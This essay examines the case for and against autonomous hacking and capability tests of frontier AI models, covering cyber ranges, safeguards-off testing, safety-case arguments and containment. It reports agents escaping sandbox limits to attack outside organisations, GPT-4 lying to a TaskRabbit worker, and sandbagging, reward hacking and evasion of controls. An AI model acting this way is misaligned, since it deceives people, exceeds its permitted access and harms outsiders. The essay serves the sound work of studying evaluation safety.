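# Autonomous capability and hacking tests of frontier AI models: the case for and against

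## What these tests are and what people object to

A capability evaluation tests the most an AI model can do at some kind of task, rather than what it usually does. Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run these evaluations before release, and so do outside organisations with early access. Many of the tests concern agents, which are models given tools and left to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Testers examine hacking closely because a model that could break into computer networks unaided would be useful to criminals and hostile states. They commonly run the hacking tests with the model's protections against misuse switched off.

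Critics say such tests create the danger they are meant to measure. Defenders answer that nobody can choose safeguards for an unmeasured ability. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute acted against real outside systems.

### One test from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Much of that work uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model proves it has completed a hacking task by retrieving a hidden piece of text. These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion involves dozens of linked steps across many machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) therefore reports on a second kind of test, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for practising or testing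 attacks. AISI named this range The Last Ones.

The range imitates a company's internal network, and the agent has to extract sensitive data from a protected database inside it. This requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the set-up. The agent runs in a simple loop in which the model reasons, issues a command, reads the output and repeats. It has Kali Linux (a standard collection of security-testing software) and some additional hacking tools. Everything runs on virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. An isolated environment like this, meant to keep a model's actions away from real systems, is called a sandbox. Containment is a broader term for everything that keeps a test's effects inside the test, including network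 rules, monitoring and staff who can stop a run.

Each attempt has a computing budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When the record of an attempt grows too long for the model to hold, a summary replaces the older part. The size of the budget affects the result a good deal. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was still completing more steps as it approached the limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with a larger budget. For a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over the years. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that this cap understates what the models can do. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate the measure.

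The score is the number of steps completed. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

How a developer responds to such a number depends on its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for hacking. A model reaches "High" if, among other things, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened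 targets given only a general instruction. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Deciding whether a range score meets a threshold takes judgement. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and the agent is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks that it already has access to. This falls short of OpenAI's wording for either level. To classify its own model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert-led trials against a hardened browser and operating system. It announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that level on 1 September.

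### Why testers take the safeguards off

A released model usually has two layers of protection against hacking requests. Its developer has trained it to refuse them, and separate filters, called classifiers, screen for misuse and block it. Both layers lower a model's test score without lowering its ability. If a model refuses the first step of The Last Ones, it scores zero and the tester learns nothing about the other 31 steps. Testers therefore use safeguards-off testing, in which they reduce the refusals or disable the filters. OpenAI gave this reason for the test that went wrong in July. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, it said it leaves out the filters to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities".

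AISI had asked for the same conditions two years earlier. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists what outside testers need from developers: a "helpful only" version of the model alongside the version meant for the public, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and the means to train the model further. AISI argued that testers who have not seen a model's full ability cannot judge the risk or whether the planned protections are enough.

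Removing safeguards is one part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Testers also refine the instructions, add software tools, allow more computing, or train the model on similar tasks. McFadyen and colleagues liken a test with a small token budget to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune the model on the same tasks they use to score it, so AISI keeps the tuning and scoring tasks separate.

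These tests measure what a model can do, not how it behaves when left to choose. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), a model has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried, even if it has no tendency to use that capability. Propensity is how often a model does something harmful or out of bounds when it could also refrain. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests this by giving agents stand-in tools that only simulate a dangerous ability, along with messages pressing them to finish the job, so that the researchers can record the agents' choices without measuring their skill.

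A model's capability and its propensity to misbehave can move in opposite directions. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, worked with OpenAI on Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on one suite, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. OpenAI also built a propensity test around very hard hacking tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure that the agent was not supposed to touch. Sol went after them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. On these figures the more capable model is also better behaved, though OpenAI ran the propensity test on its own product. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

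Propensity also depends on circumstances, which is one reason testers rely on capability. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that, for agents that will meet unknown agents in open environments, the less a deployer knows about the conditions of use, the more it has to rely on assessing what the system could do.

### Who tests, and at what stage

Developers do much of the testing themselves, but they also bring in third-party evaluators, which are companies, non-profits or government institutes that test models they did not build. Irregular is one such company, METR is a research non-profit best known for measuring the length of software tasks that agents can complete, and AISI is the leading government institute. Their access depends largely on developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told the news site Axios that because companies let testers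 in voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days with a model, down from weeks. AISI estimated in 2024 that a standard round of tests with some manual work takes one to two weeks, and a deep round takes several weeks.

Models are usually tested before release, which made sense when the public was the first to encounter their full abilities. Developers now use unreleased models as agents inside their own companies. OpenAI introduced tests of Astra's conduct that could block its internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before staff could use it more widely as a coding agent. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wants outsiders involved even earlier, during training, arguing that a badly behaved model will do harm "during training or internal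 evals already". Models also change between stages. After Anthropic had announced one model, a newer version of it raised the number of completed attempts on The Last Ones from 3 to 6.

### Four versions of the same test

Take a cyber range like The Last Ones and vary two settings, the model's safeguards against misuse and the agent's connection to the internet.

| | Internet off | Internet on |
|---|---|---|
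| **Safeguards on** | *Would reveal:* whether an ordinary user could get the public version of the model to carry out the attack on a closed network. *Could go wrong:* mostly the reading of the result, because a refusal can pass for inability. | *Would reveal:* roughly what the product would do for a user in daily life, with web research and downloads to hand. *Could go wrong:* whatever slips past the filters can land on a real system; the agent may also look up the solution. |
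| **Safeguards off** | *Would reveal:* the skill in the model itself, with no refusals to hide it and no outside help to add to it. *Could go wrong:* everything depends on the sandbox, and the agent under test is good at finding flaws in such systems. | *Would reveal:* the nearest thing to what a capable attacker could do with an unrestricted model. *Could go wrong:* the agent can reach real people and organisations without escaping from anything. |

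Both July incidents belong in the bottom row. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no open internet connection, but according to the company's August summary, they exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and got into other organisations' systems. Turning the internet off therefore keeps agents offline only if the sandbox holds. AISI had deliberately left the connection open, partly so that agents could download tools. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and none of them broke out of the sandbox.

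The top row looks safer, and OpenAI believes, based on testing after its incident, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. But OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, and its conclusion doesn't establish how much of the models' ability a test with those safeguards would have shown.

The table leaves out another setting, monitoring. A tester can disable the filters that block hacking and still have a system watch the agent and stop it if it strays. In July, AISI had no monitoring built for this purpose, and its general security alerts detected the traffic afterwards. OpenAI has since put monitoring on all agentic uses of Astra, including training and evaluation, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

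### Five objections that often run together

People who oppose these tests may object to quite different things, and a response to one objection often doesn't address the others.

Some people oppose testing altogether because they think drawing out a dangerous ability is itself hazardous. This concern has some merit, as AISI acknowledged in 2024 that evaluators' work might produce systems riskier than the ones they received. But a model keeps the abilities it gained in training whether or not anyone tests it. The objection is strongest as part of a case against building such models at all, and much weaker if training and release continue as before.

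Others would stop testing until containment is better. OpenAI did a limited version of this in August 2026, when it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. It is hard to say when testing could resume. Chan doubts that anyone can build a box that is secure against something much smarter than its builders. If he is right, containment will never be good enough for the most capable models, and this demand amounts to not testing them at all.

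Some critics accept testing but object to removing safeguards or connecting models to the internet. These are separate objections, as the table shows, and a tester can address one without the other. AISI used to allow internet access by default in hacking tests, but staff must now justify it case by case. None of its announced changes ends the practice of switching off developers' filters.

A different concern is that testing could spread access and know-how, which is a reason to restrict who may test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of shared research aims, warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. AISI tells each staff member only what they need to know and uses code names for companies and tests. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), by contrast, presents an open set of cyber ranges and argues that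 open evaluation is becoming necessary to observe these capabilities under realistic, reproducible conditions. Limiting testing to a short list of approved testers would leave fewer people able to misuse a powerful model, but also fewer able to contradict its developer.

The last objection is to how developers use the tests, and holds that nobody should rely on the results for release decisions. It has considerable support among people who run or study evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability and that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young to certify a system as safe. Reporting is also patchy. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of results on the benchmarks they studied and found that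 42 gave no token budget.

Reward hacking and evaluation awareness add to the doubt, and Chan says that both are growing. Reward hacking is getting the score for a task without doing the task as intended. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test, which makes its good conduct there harder to interpret.

This objection is stronger when a model fails a test than when it passes. Completing a range is fairly good evidence that a model can complete similar ones, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control technology, but the next version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Safer test settings also tend to lower scores, because filters and a closed network both limit what an agent can do. A critic who wants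 the filters on and the internet off, and who also distrusts the scores because they understate the worst case, is making conflicting demands.

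## The argument for testing before release

The case for testing rests on four premises. A model has its abilities whether or not anyone measures them. Attackers will look for those abilities once they can reach the model. Developers have to match their safeguards to what the model can do. And it is safer to discover a model's abilities in a supervised test than in the outside world. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of this case. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of universities and research groups.

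### The four premises

A model acquires its abilities in training rather than being programmed with each one. Shevlane and colleagues warned that some abilities, including skill at hacking, could appear without anyone seeking them. Others go unnoticed for a while. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that the same model, with nothing added, performed significantly better when prompted to reason step by step.

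The premise is less secure when testers train the model further, because training can add an ability as well as uncover one. Beth Barnes ran the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit; the team later became METR. In the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), she conceded that her team might sometimes be the main people training a model towards harmful ends. In those cases she preferred a harmless substitute. For example, to learn whether safety training removes hidden deception, testers could teach a model to make snide remarks in its private reasoning, then check whether safety training removes them.

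The second premise is that a model may be able to do more after the test than it did during it. METR (2024) recommends measuring what a model can do with some enhancement, since users of a popular model will try many prompts and tools, and a thief or an employee could retrain it. Outside testers may also suspect that a developer has adjusted the model to fail their tasks. A related report by METR (2024) suggests adding a safety margin to the result, because the developer may improve the model before the next round of tests. All this assumes that people outside the test will get hold of the model, and far fewer people can probe it if the developer keeps it in-house. Barnes nevertheless thought that internal use could be almost as risky as general release, and she wanted companies to pass a safety evaluation before they built a much larger model.

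A developer could avoid the third premise by giving every model the strictest protection available, but that would be expensive and would keep harmless models from people with good uses for them. Testing lets the developer choose which models to restrict. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it misbehaved by itself. The developer could then delay training, build a smaller model, restrict access or tighten security against theft. The test protects people only if the developer would act differently depending on the result.

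The fourth premise is that discovering an ability in a test is safer than discovering it after release. A test involves relatively few copies of the model, and staff can watch them and stop the run. After release, the developer may learn of an ability only when somebody has used it. However, Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread itself could end with the model spreading. An early public dispute over this premise concerned a test of that ability.

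### The GPT-4 test and the dispute over it

OpenAI gave ARC access to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Barnes's team wanted to know whether the model could replicate autonomously, which means copying itself to a new server and earning the money to keep running there. The team assumed that no human would resist, so that the result would reflect the worst case.

The testers told GPT-4 that it was running on a cloud server, explained which commands it could use, and gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. They first asked it for plans and judged whether the plans could work. They then tested it on individual steps, such as renting and setting up a server, while a researcher ran its commands and reported the results to it. When GPT-4 failed, the testers sometimes corrected the mistake to see how much further it would get. Barnes explained that they could not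 fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the behaviour they wanted), so they fixed by hand the errors they expected fine-tuning to remove.

GPT-4 had no good way to browse the web, so a person browsed on its instructions. Through that person, the model tried to get a worker from TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle for telling humans from software). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. For steps that could have hurt someone, ARC used its own staff or consenting volunteers as targets, or skipped an illegal step and told the model it had succeeded.

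OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating autonomously. The evidence was thin because ARC had tested earlier versions of GPT-4 without fine-tuning them, and the released version could handle longer texts and was better at some kinds of problem-solving. Even people who supported the test regarded it mainly as practice for more thorough ones.

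Readers of the system card soon argued online over whether the test had been reckless. Critics noted that ARC had given a model of unknown ability access to cloud servers and, through an intermediary, to a member of the public who had not agreed to take part. They said that if GPT-4 had been able to escape, ARC might have learned this from an actual escape. One critic compared the test to spraying a new strain of Ebola around an airport to see whether it caused a pandemic, when a high-security laboratory was available. This critic did not think GPT-4 was dangerous, but worried about the precedent, because the same procedure could be disastrous with a much more capable successor, whose actions a human supervisor might not understand.

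Defenders answered that ARC had added very little risk. OpenAI's staff and some of its customers had already been using GPT-4 with less supervision, and the public was about to get it. One defender put the overall chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at around 80%, but the chance of one starting in an ARC test at far below 1%. A member of ARC similarly thought the test was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than the release of GPT-4, and that training its successor was riskier still. On this view, underestimating a model was a bigger danger than a test accident. The ARC member accepted that the comparison would need more care as models improved and testers began to fine-tune them.

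The defenders had the better case on GPT-4 itself. A model that struggled to carry out its own plans was unlikely to outwit the researcher who typed its commands, and ordinary users were about to connect it to the internet anyway. The critics' argument about precedent has held up better, as the incidents of July 2026 showed.

ARC's team tightened its procedures after the GPT-4 test. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* describes a later set of experiments in which a person supervised every run and approved every action in the web browser, though experimenters sometimes let the agent take several other routine steps at a time. They had instructions to stop if the agent was about to deal with someone who had not consented. The team admitted that a sufficiently able agent might disguise a harmful action as an innocent one, but judged from its own results that the agents it was testing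 could not. It added that such tests were the way to learn when to be more careful.

This is somewhat circular, because the test is safe only if the model lacks abilities that the test has yet to measure. Barnes recommended increasing the scale of models in reasonably small increments, with a check at each. This can reduce the problem, because the results from one model indicate how much containment the next will need. It fails if ability jumps between two checks or if the earlier check missed something.

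### The inability argument

For several years, if a model could not do something dangerous in a test, developers considered it safe to release in that respect. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. A safety case is a structured argument, common in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that a system is unlikely to cause serich harm in a particular setting. An inability argument supports that case with the claim that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even with no monitoring and plenty of computing power.

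Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer would support that claim. A team of experts playing the attacker lists ways in which users or the model could cause the harm, then designs proxy tasks that a model must be able to do to carry out the listed attacks. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning aimed at them, and that such fine-tuning reliably brings out this kind of ability. It also has to show that the model will not gain the ability while in use, and that its experts are about as good as real attackers at devising strategies. Clymer and colleagues consider that last claim hard to justify, because the experts will not find the best supporting software for every task. They suggest that the developer monitor improvements in such software and reassess the model when those improvements are significant.

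The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* gives a more concrete version of this for hacking. It summarises a paper, *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*, that breaks the claim of acceptable cyber risk into narrower claims, each with its own evidence. The developer first divides the risk into cases, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One case might be a technically skilled person without hacking expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest cases, reasoning that a model that can't do these very probably can't do harder ones. It then represents each case with capture-the-flag tasks and explains why they would have revealed the ability if the model had it. The explanation has to cover both deliberate underperformance by the model, known as sandbagging, and lack of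 effort by the testers.

The argument works best for models that fail by a wide margin. AISI says confidence in it should fall as scores approach a capability threshold. Near the threshold, the argument becomes sensitive to small doubts about whether the tasks resemble real attacks, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model was trying. According to AISI, any claim that capability results show a system to be safe implicitly relies on this argument.

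By early 2025, the gap between AI models and human experts was shrinking. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of Lab-Bench, a set of biology tasks released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", meaning arguments that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. He was roughly right about hacking. In 2026, Mythos Preview completed a full simulated network attack, and OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level.

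Proxy tasks are deliberately easier than a real attack, so that a model's failure is reassuring. Completing them doesn't show that the model can do the harm, and developers have tended to respond by writing harder tests. This can go on for some time, with each result too weak to justify an expensive precaution, and the model may become dangerous before anyone has built a test that would persuade the people in charge.

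Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move to other arguments as models improved. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm if left alone, but claims that monitoring and other restrictions will prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model will behave well even though it could do harm. Clymer and colleagues suggested that people might eventually have to rely on the judgement of AI advisers that had proved trustworthy.

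Lawrence Chan, then at METR, described the first of these changes to Transformer. Developers would stop claiming that the AI cannot do dangerous things and start claiming that it cannot do them "given we're looking at it super hard". Redwood Research builds tests for such claims. Shlegeris compared the approach to bank security, which assumes that some tellers are dishonest and tries to make theft difficult for them. In a control evaluation, human experts propose ways for a model to get round the safeguards, and the test measures whether the model could carry them out.

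Capability tests remain necessary even when they no longer show that a model is harmless, because a developer cannot judge whether monitoring will stop an attack without some idea of how good the attack might be. AISI expects later safety cases to keep relying on some claims of inability. For example, a company that depends on filters against human misuse still has to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm on its own. Control arguments also use the same reasoning as inability arguments, but the developer has to show that the model cannot defeat the safeguards. Test results therefore still help developers decide how strong the safeguards need to be and how closely to guard the model against theft.

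When Transformer asked Chan whether the field was ready for the change, he answered "not at all", because tests of countermeasures were still rudimentary and had no common standard. A developer that finds its model dangerous therefore has no established way to show that its protections are adequate. It still knows more than a developer that has not tested, and it can act on that knowledge if it is willing to delay release.

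### Testing as a lower bound on danger

If an AI model completes a task, it can do at least that much. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model on this observation. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale from mild to severe, and the testers' estimate is the highest point at which any test detects an ability. The true level may be higher, because tests can miss abilities, but it cannot be lower, because they assume no false alarms.

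How far the estimate falls short depends on the detection rate, which expresses how thoroughly the tests cover each part of the scale. Suppose that an AI model has passed a danger threshold. Testers will miss the crossing only if every test between the threshold and the model's true level fails to detect it. If the detection rate is a constant k, and the AI model is d units past the threshold, the chance of missing it is

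P(miss) = e^(−k × d)

With k = 0.5 and d = 5, this is about 8%. If k is 2, it drops below 1 in 20,000. When coverage varies, the integral of the detection rate over the whole stretch replaces k × d. When the rate is constant, the average shortfall in the estimate levels off at about 1/k, so weaker tests leave a larger gap between what testers have seen and what the model can do.

Bova and colleagues then examined what happens when the tests run out. In their examples, the scale goes from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI models advance one unit per period. The delays below are averages for the cases in which testers eventually notice that a model has crossed the threshold.

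| Coverage of the scale | Chance of missing the crossing | Average delay, in periods |
|---|---|---|
| High detection rate throughout | close to 0 | 0.5 |
| Low detection rate throughout | just under 10% | 1.5 |
| High up to level 6, then very low | about 10% | just under 0.5 |
| Low up to level 6, then very low | about 40% | 1.27 |

The last row shows a shorter average delay than the second only because the average leaves out the many crossings that are never detected. Moving the threshold higher, into the part of the scale with few tests, raises the chance of missing the crossing above 80%. When testers put nearly all their effort into severe abilities, they have little idea how fast models are approaching the threshold, and they notice the crossing about one period later than with even coverage. Bova and colleagues advise dividing effort between tests near the current estimate and tests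 of more severe abilities.

These figures are only illustrative, and real testers would struggle to estimate their own detection rates. Danger may also not fit on one scale, since a model can be good at finding software flaws but poor at staying unnoticed. But the finding about coverage does not depend much on the exact numbers. AISI's shorter hacking tasks already have this coverage problem. Without a cap on computing, the newest models succeed too often for the results to show how much more they could do.

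A good estimate is also useless if nobody acts on it. One obstacle Bova and colleagues list is motivated reasoning, in which a company close to a deadline dismisses a warning as a false alarm and looks for tests that support the dismissal. Another is reporting risk only after safeguards are in place, which can hide a high underlying danger behind protections that are still new. Competition worsens both problems, because a company racing to release first has less time for tests and more to lose from a bad result.

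### When a test is worth its risk

The arguments so far suggest a break-even rule. Testing pays when

q × r × H > a × L + C

Here q is the chance that the dangerous ability is present, r is the chance that the test finds it and changes a decision, and H is the harm that the changed decision averts. For the test itself, a is the chance of an accident, L is the resulting loss, and C is the cost. H, L and C must be in the same units.

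Suppose, purely for illustration, that q = 0.1, r = 0.5, H = 1,000, a = 0.05, L = 100 and C = 5. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50, and the expected cost is 0.05 × 100 + 5 = 10, so the test is well worth running. If r is 0.05 instead, the benefit falls to 5, which is less than the cost, and the test does more harm than good. With the other values unchanged, the test breaks even at r = 0.1.

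r is the chance that the test detects the ability multiplied by the chance that somebody then acts. If the test detects the ability 60% of the time, as in the worst row of the table above, and the developer acts on half of its warnings, r is 0.3 and the benefit of 30 still exceeds the cost of 10. If the developer acts on only one warning in twenty, even a test with 90% detection is not worth running, because r is 0.045 and the benefit is only 4.5. A developer that ignores its test results cannot make up for it by testing more thoroughly.

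a and L also rise with the model's ability. A better hacker is more likely to get out of a sandbox and can do more damage once outside. If a rises to 0.2 and L to 400, the expected cost becomes 85, more than the original benefit of 50. But a more capable model is also more likely to have the dangerous ability, and doubling q to 0.2 raises the benefit to 100. Whether the test is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the benefit or the cost grows faster, which may differ between kinds of test. Testers can also reduce a by spending more on containment. If q is 0.1 and L is still 400, spending an extra 20 units to bring a back down to 0.05 reduces the total cost to 45, slightly less than the benefit of 50.

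The rule also exposes a difficulty in the defence of the GPT-4 test. The term a should include only the danger that the test adds to what would have happened anyway. If a company is certain to release a model within weeks, a supervised test adds little danger, as ARC's defenders said. But the test then can't change the decision to release, so r is small too. It could still lead the company to strengthen the safeguards at release, or warn others to prepare. To get the full benefit, though, the company has to be willing to hold the model back. The release might then never happen, so the added risk of the test no longer looks small.

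## The arguments that testing does harm

The break-even rule counts only the harm a test could do through an accident. Critics have three further complaints: testers can spread the abilities they study, they often test too late, and developers trust a model too much when it seems to lack a dangerous ability. Each complaint affects a different part of the rule, and only some are reasons to test less.

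### An agent told to attack may attack something real

In a safeguards-off hacking test, testers give a capable model attack tools and instruct it to break in. They also want the agent to persist when blocked, because an agent that gives up early looks less able than it is. If the sandbox has a flaw, or the agent misjudges where the exercise ends, that persistence can harm outsiders. In August 2026 an article from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, called such tests "high-risk operations in themselves".

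OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed a total of four incidents. In several cases the models noticed signs that they had broken into a real system, and only one stopped as a result. Anthropic had falsely told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The set-up of a test can therefore impair an agent's judgement, because an agent that believes everything around it is simulated has a reason to explain away evidence that it has reached a real system.

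According to an article in The Conversation, developers rely on two shaky assumptions when they claim that they can build and release such models safely. The first is that a model's ability to recognise real harm and stop will grow at least as fast as its ability to cause harm. The second is that the model will interpret its guardrails correctly and consistently. In a safeguards-off test, testers deliberately weaken the guardrails, so they depend even more on the model's own restraint and on containment.

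This argument concerns a, the chance of an accident, and L, the loss if one happens. It also concerns whose losses L should include. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, which had not agreed to take part in a test. A developer that counts only its own losses will run tests that are too risky for everyone else.

The best reply to these doubts is that they apply just as much to the finished product. If a model cannot tell an exercise from reality, customers and company staff will run into the same problem, with less supervision. The known damage is also modest so far. AISI reported that its agents' attempts against outsiders failed and that it knew of no real-world harm. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did more, getting into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Dan Lahav, who is not a neutral judge because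 his company, Irregular, sells such tests, expects more hacks by AI. But in The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* (2026), he argues that the technology can ultimately make computer systems more secure by finding flaws for people to fix.

The comparison with ordinary use is weaker if the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have prevented the July attack, as the company believes. In that case, the test created a danger that customers using those products would not have. Testers who say they must remove safeguards because they make a large difference can't also claim that removing them adds no risk.

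The accident argument therefore justifies better containment, live monitoring and fewer runs with the most capable models, all of which reduce a or L. It also justifies stopping a test when the testers cannot make the expected loss smaller than the benefit. This is more likely when a model is very good at hacking and the sandbox may not contain it than when a model struggles to finish a simple exercise.

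### Testers can spread what they study

A test can do harm without any accident if it helps somebody else build or use a dangerous model. Shevlane and colleagues, who support testing, warned about four things that testers produce:

- *Results.* A published result can show that a new kind of attack is possible, and that may be enough to attract investment in it. Shevlane and colleagues recall a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.
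- *Test tasks.* Another developer can use them as training material.
- *Elicitation methods.* Prompts and training data that draw out one model's abilities may work on similar models, so they are useful to attackers too.
- *Trained models.* If testers deliberately train a model to be dangerous, somebody may steal or misuse it.

Competitors also learn from test results. A rival that sees a strong score before release may hurry its own model out and spend less time on safety. Because dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability, the rival may also infer from the score that it is falling behind. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers could tell each other only when a model had passed certain high thresholds, and give details after release. But in one mathematical model of an AI race, publishing capabilities is the most dangerous policy only when the race is highly decisive,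 meaning that extra investment is very likely to bring victory. In less decisive races, revealing capabilities is safer than hiding them.

Public tests can also become training targets. A developer might train on them deliberately, which Shevlane and colleagues compare to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, or accidentally, by collecting the tasks along with other text from the internet. Either way, a good result no longer means much. Even developers who never train on the tests may gradually select for training methods that produce models good at appearing safe, if they abandon models that fail and keep the methods that produce passes. Shevlane and colleagues advise keeping some tests private.

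Most of these harms count toward C, the cost of the test, because they can occur even when containment holds. Leaks and thefts count as accidents, which a and L cover. Training a model on the test reduces r, the chance that the test finds the ability and changes a decision.

In 2023, a researcher who had encouraged ARC's team to test for dangerous capabilities gave the fullest reply. He argued that sharing tasks, results and accounts of how agents succeed and fail makes powerful AI less risky, even if it also attracts investment. In his view, developers take too few precautions when they underestimate their models, and even a cautious developer can fail if it wrongly believes, for instance, that its models can't distinguish tests from the real world. Governments, he said, respond largely to what they think AI can do. He thought the people pushing progress fastest already have a good sense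 of their models, so publication mainly informs outsiders. He put the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the harm from speeding up AI, though he called this a wild guess.

Part of his reasoning was about timing. He thought that if publishing a result brought AI progress forward by one day, later progress might slow by about half a day, since developers would already have made some of the easier improvements. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, and that the value of policy work would rise even more. On those figures, safety researchers would lose one day now and gain half a day later that is worth twice as much, so their gain would equal their loss. Policymakers would gain more than they lost. The numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how progress could speed up now without reducing the useful time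 to prepare.

He was also optimistic about agents, because they worked through steps a person could understand. A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* agreed that sharing was good overall but doubted that better agents would help safety. The commenter expected developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results whether or not people can follow its steps. The original argument also included the hope that agents could become as useful as humans before serious reward hacking appeared. This looks doubtful after July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked another company while trying to do well on a test. His case for sharing does not depend on this optimism, because better public understanding of AI would be valuable either way.

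A larger gap in the reply is that he was mostly concerned with AI systems seizing power, rather than with people misusing them. A criminal can directly use a good set of hacking tools, while the public learns little from it. Governments and the owners of vulnerable systems can learn from a score without attackers finding out how to reproduce the result, so testers can publish scores more freely than methods.

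Withholding a score also has a limited effect. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between the best closed models and openly available ones at four to eight months. Those few months can matter to people repairing their systems, but the ability will probably spread anyway.

The spread argument is thus mainly about what testers publish and how well they protect the rest. It is a reason to avoid a test only when the test requires a new and dangerous method or model. Keeping tests private does make testing more expensive, since testers must replace them as models outgrow them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that models need only months to master evaluations meant to challenge them for years. Axios also reports that the computing needed for bigger tests is making accurate measures of hacking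 skill too expensive to build.

### Testing just before release comes too late

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that the usual timetable for testing is wrong for powerful AI models, because they can endanger the public while still inside the company that built them. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and run clinical trials of medical devices before selling them, which makes sense when the main danger is to the customer.

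Thieves could steal the model, or use the company's research secrets to build their own. Employees could misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. An AI agent working inside the company could also pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. Some of this could happen during training, as METR noted, so a test in the last weeks before release would be too late to prevent it.

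Theft is a particular problem because the company cannot easily undo the decision that made it possible, which was to train the model. It can end public misuse by withdrawing the model and internal misuse by stopping its staff from using it, but somebody could still steal the model file, even if the company cancels the release.

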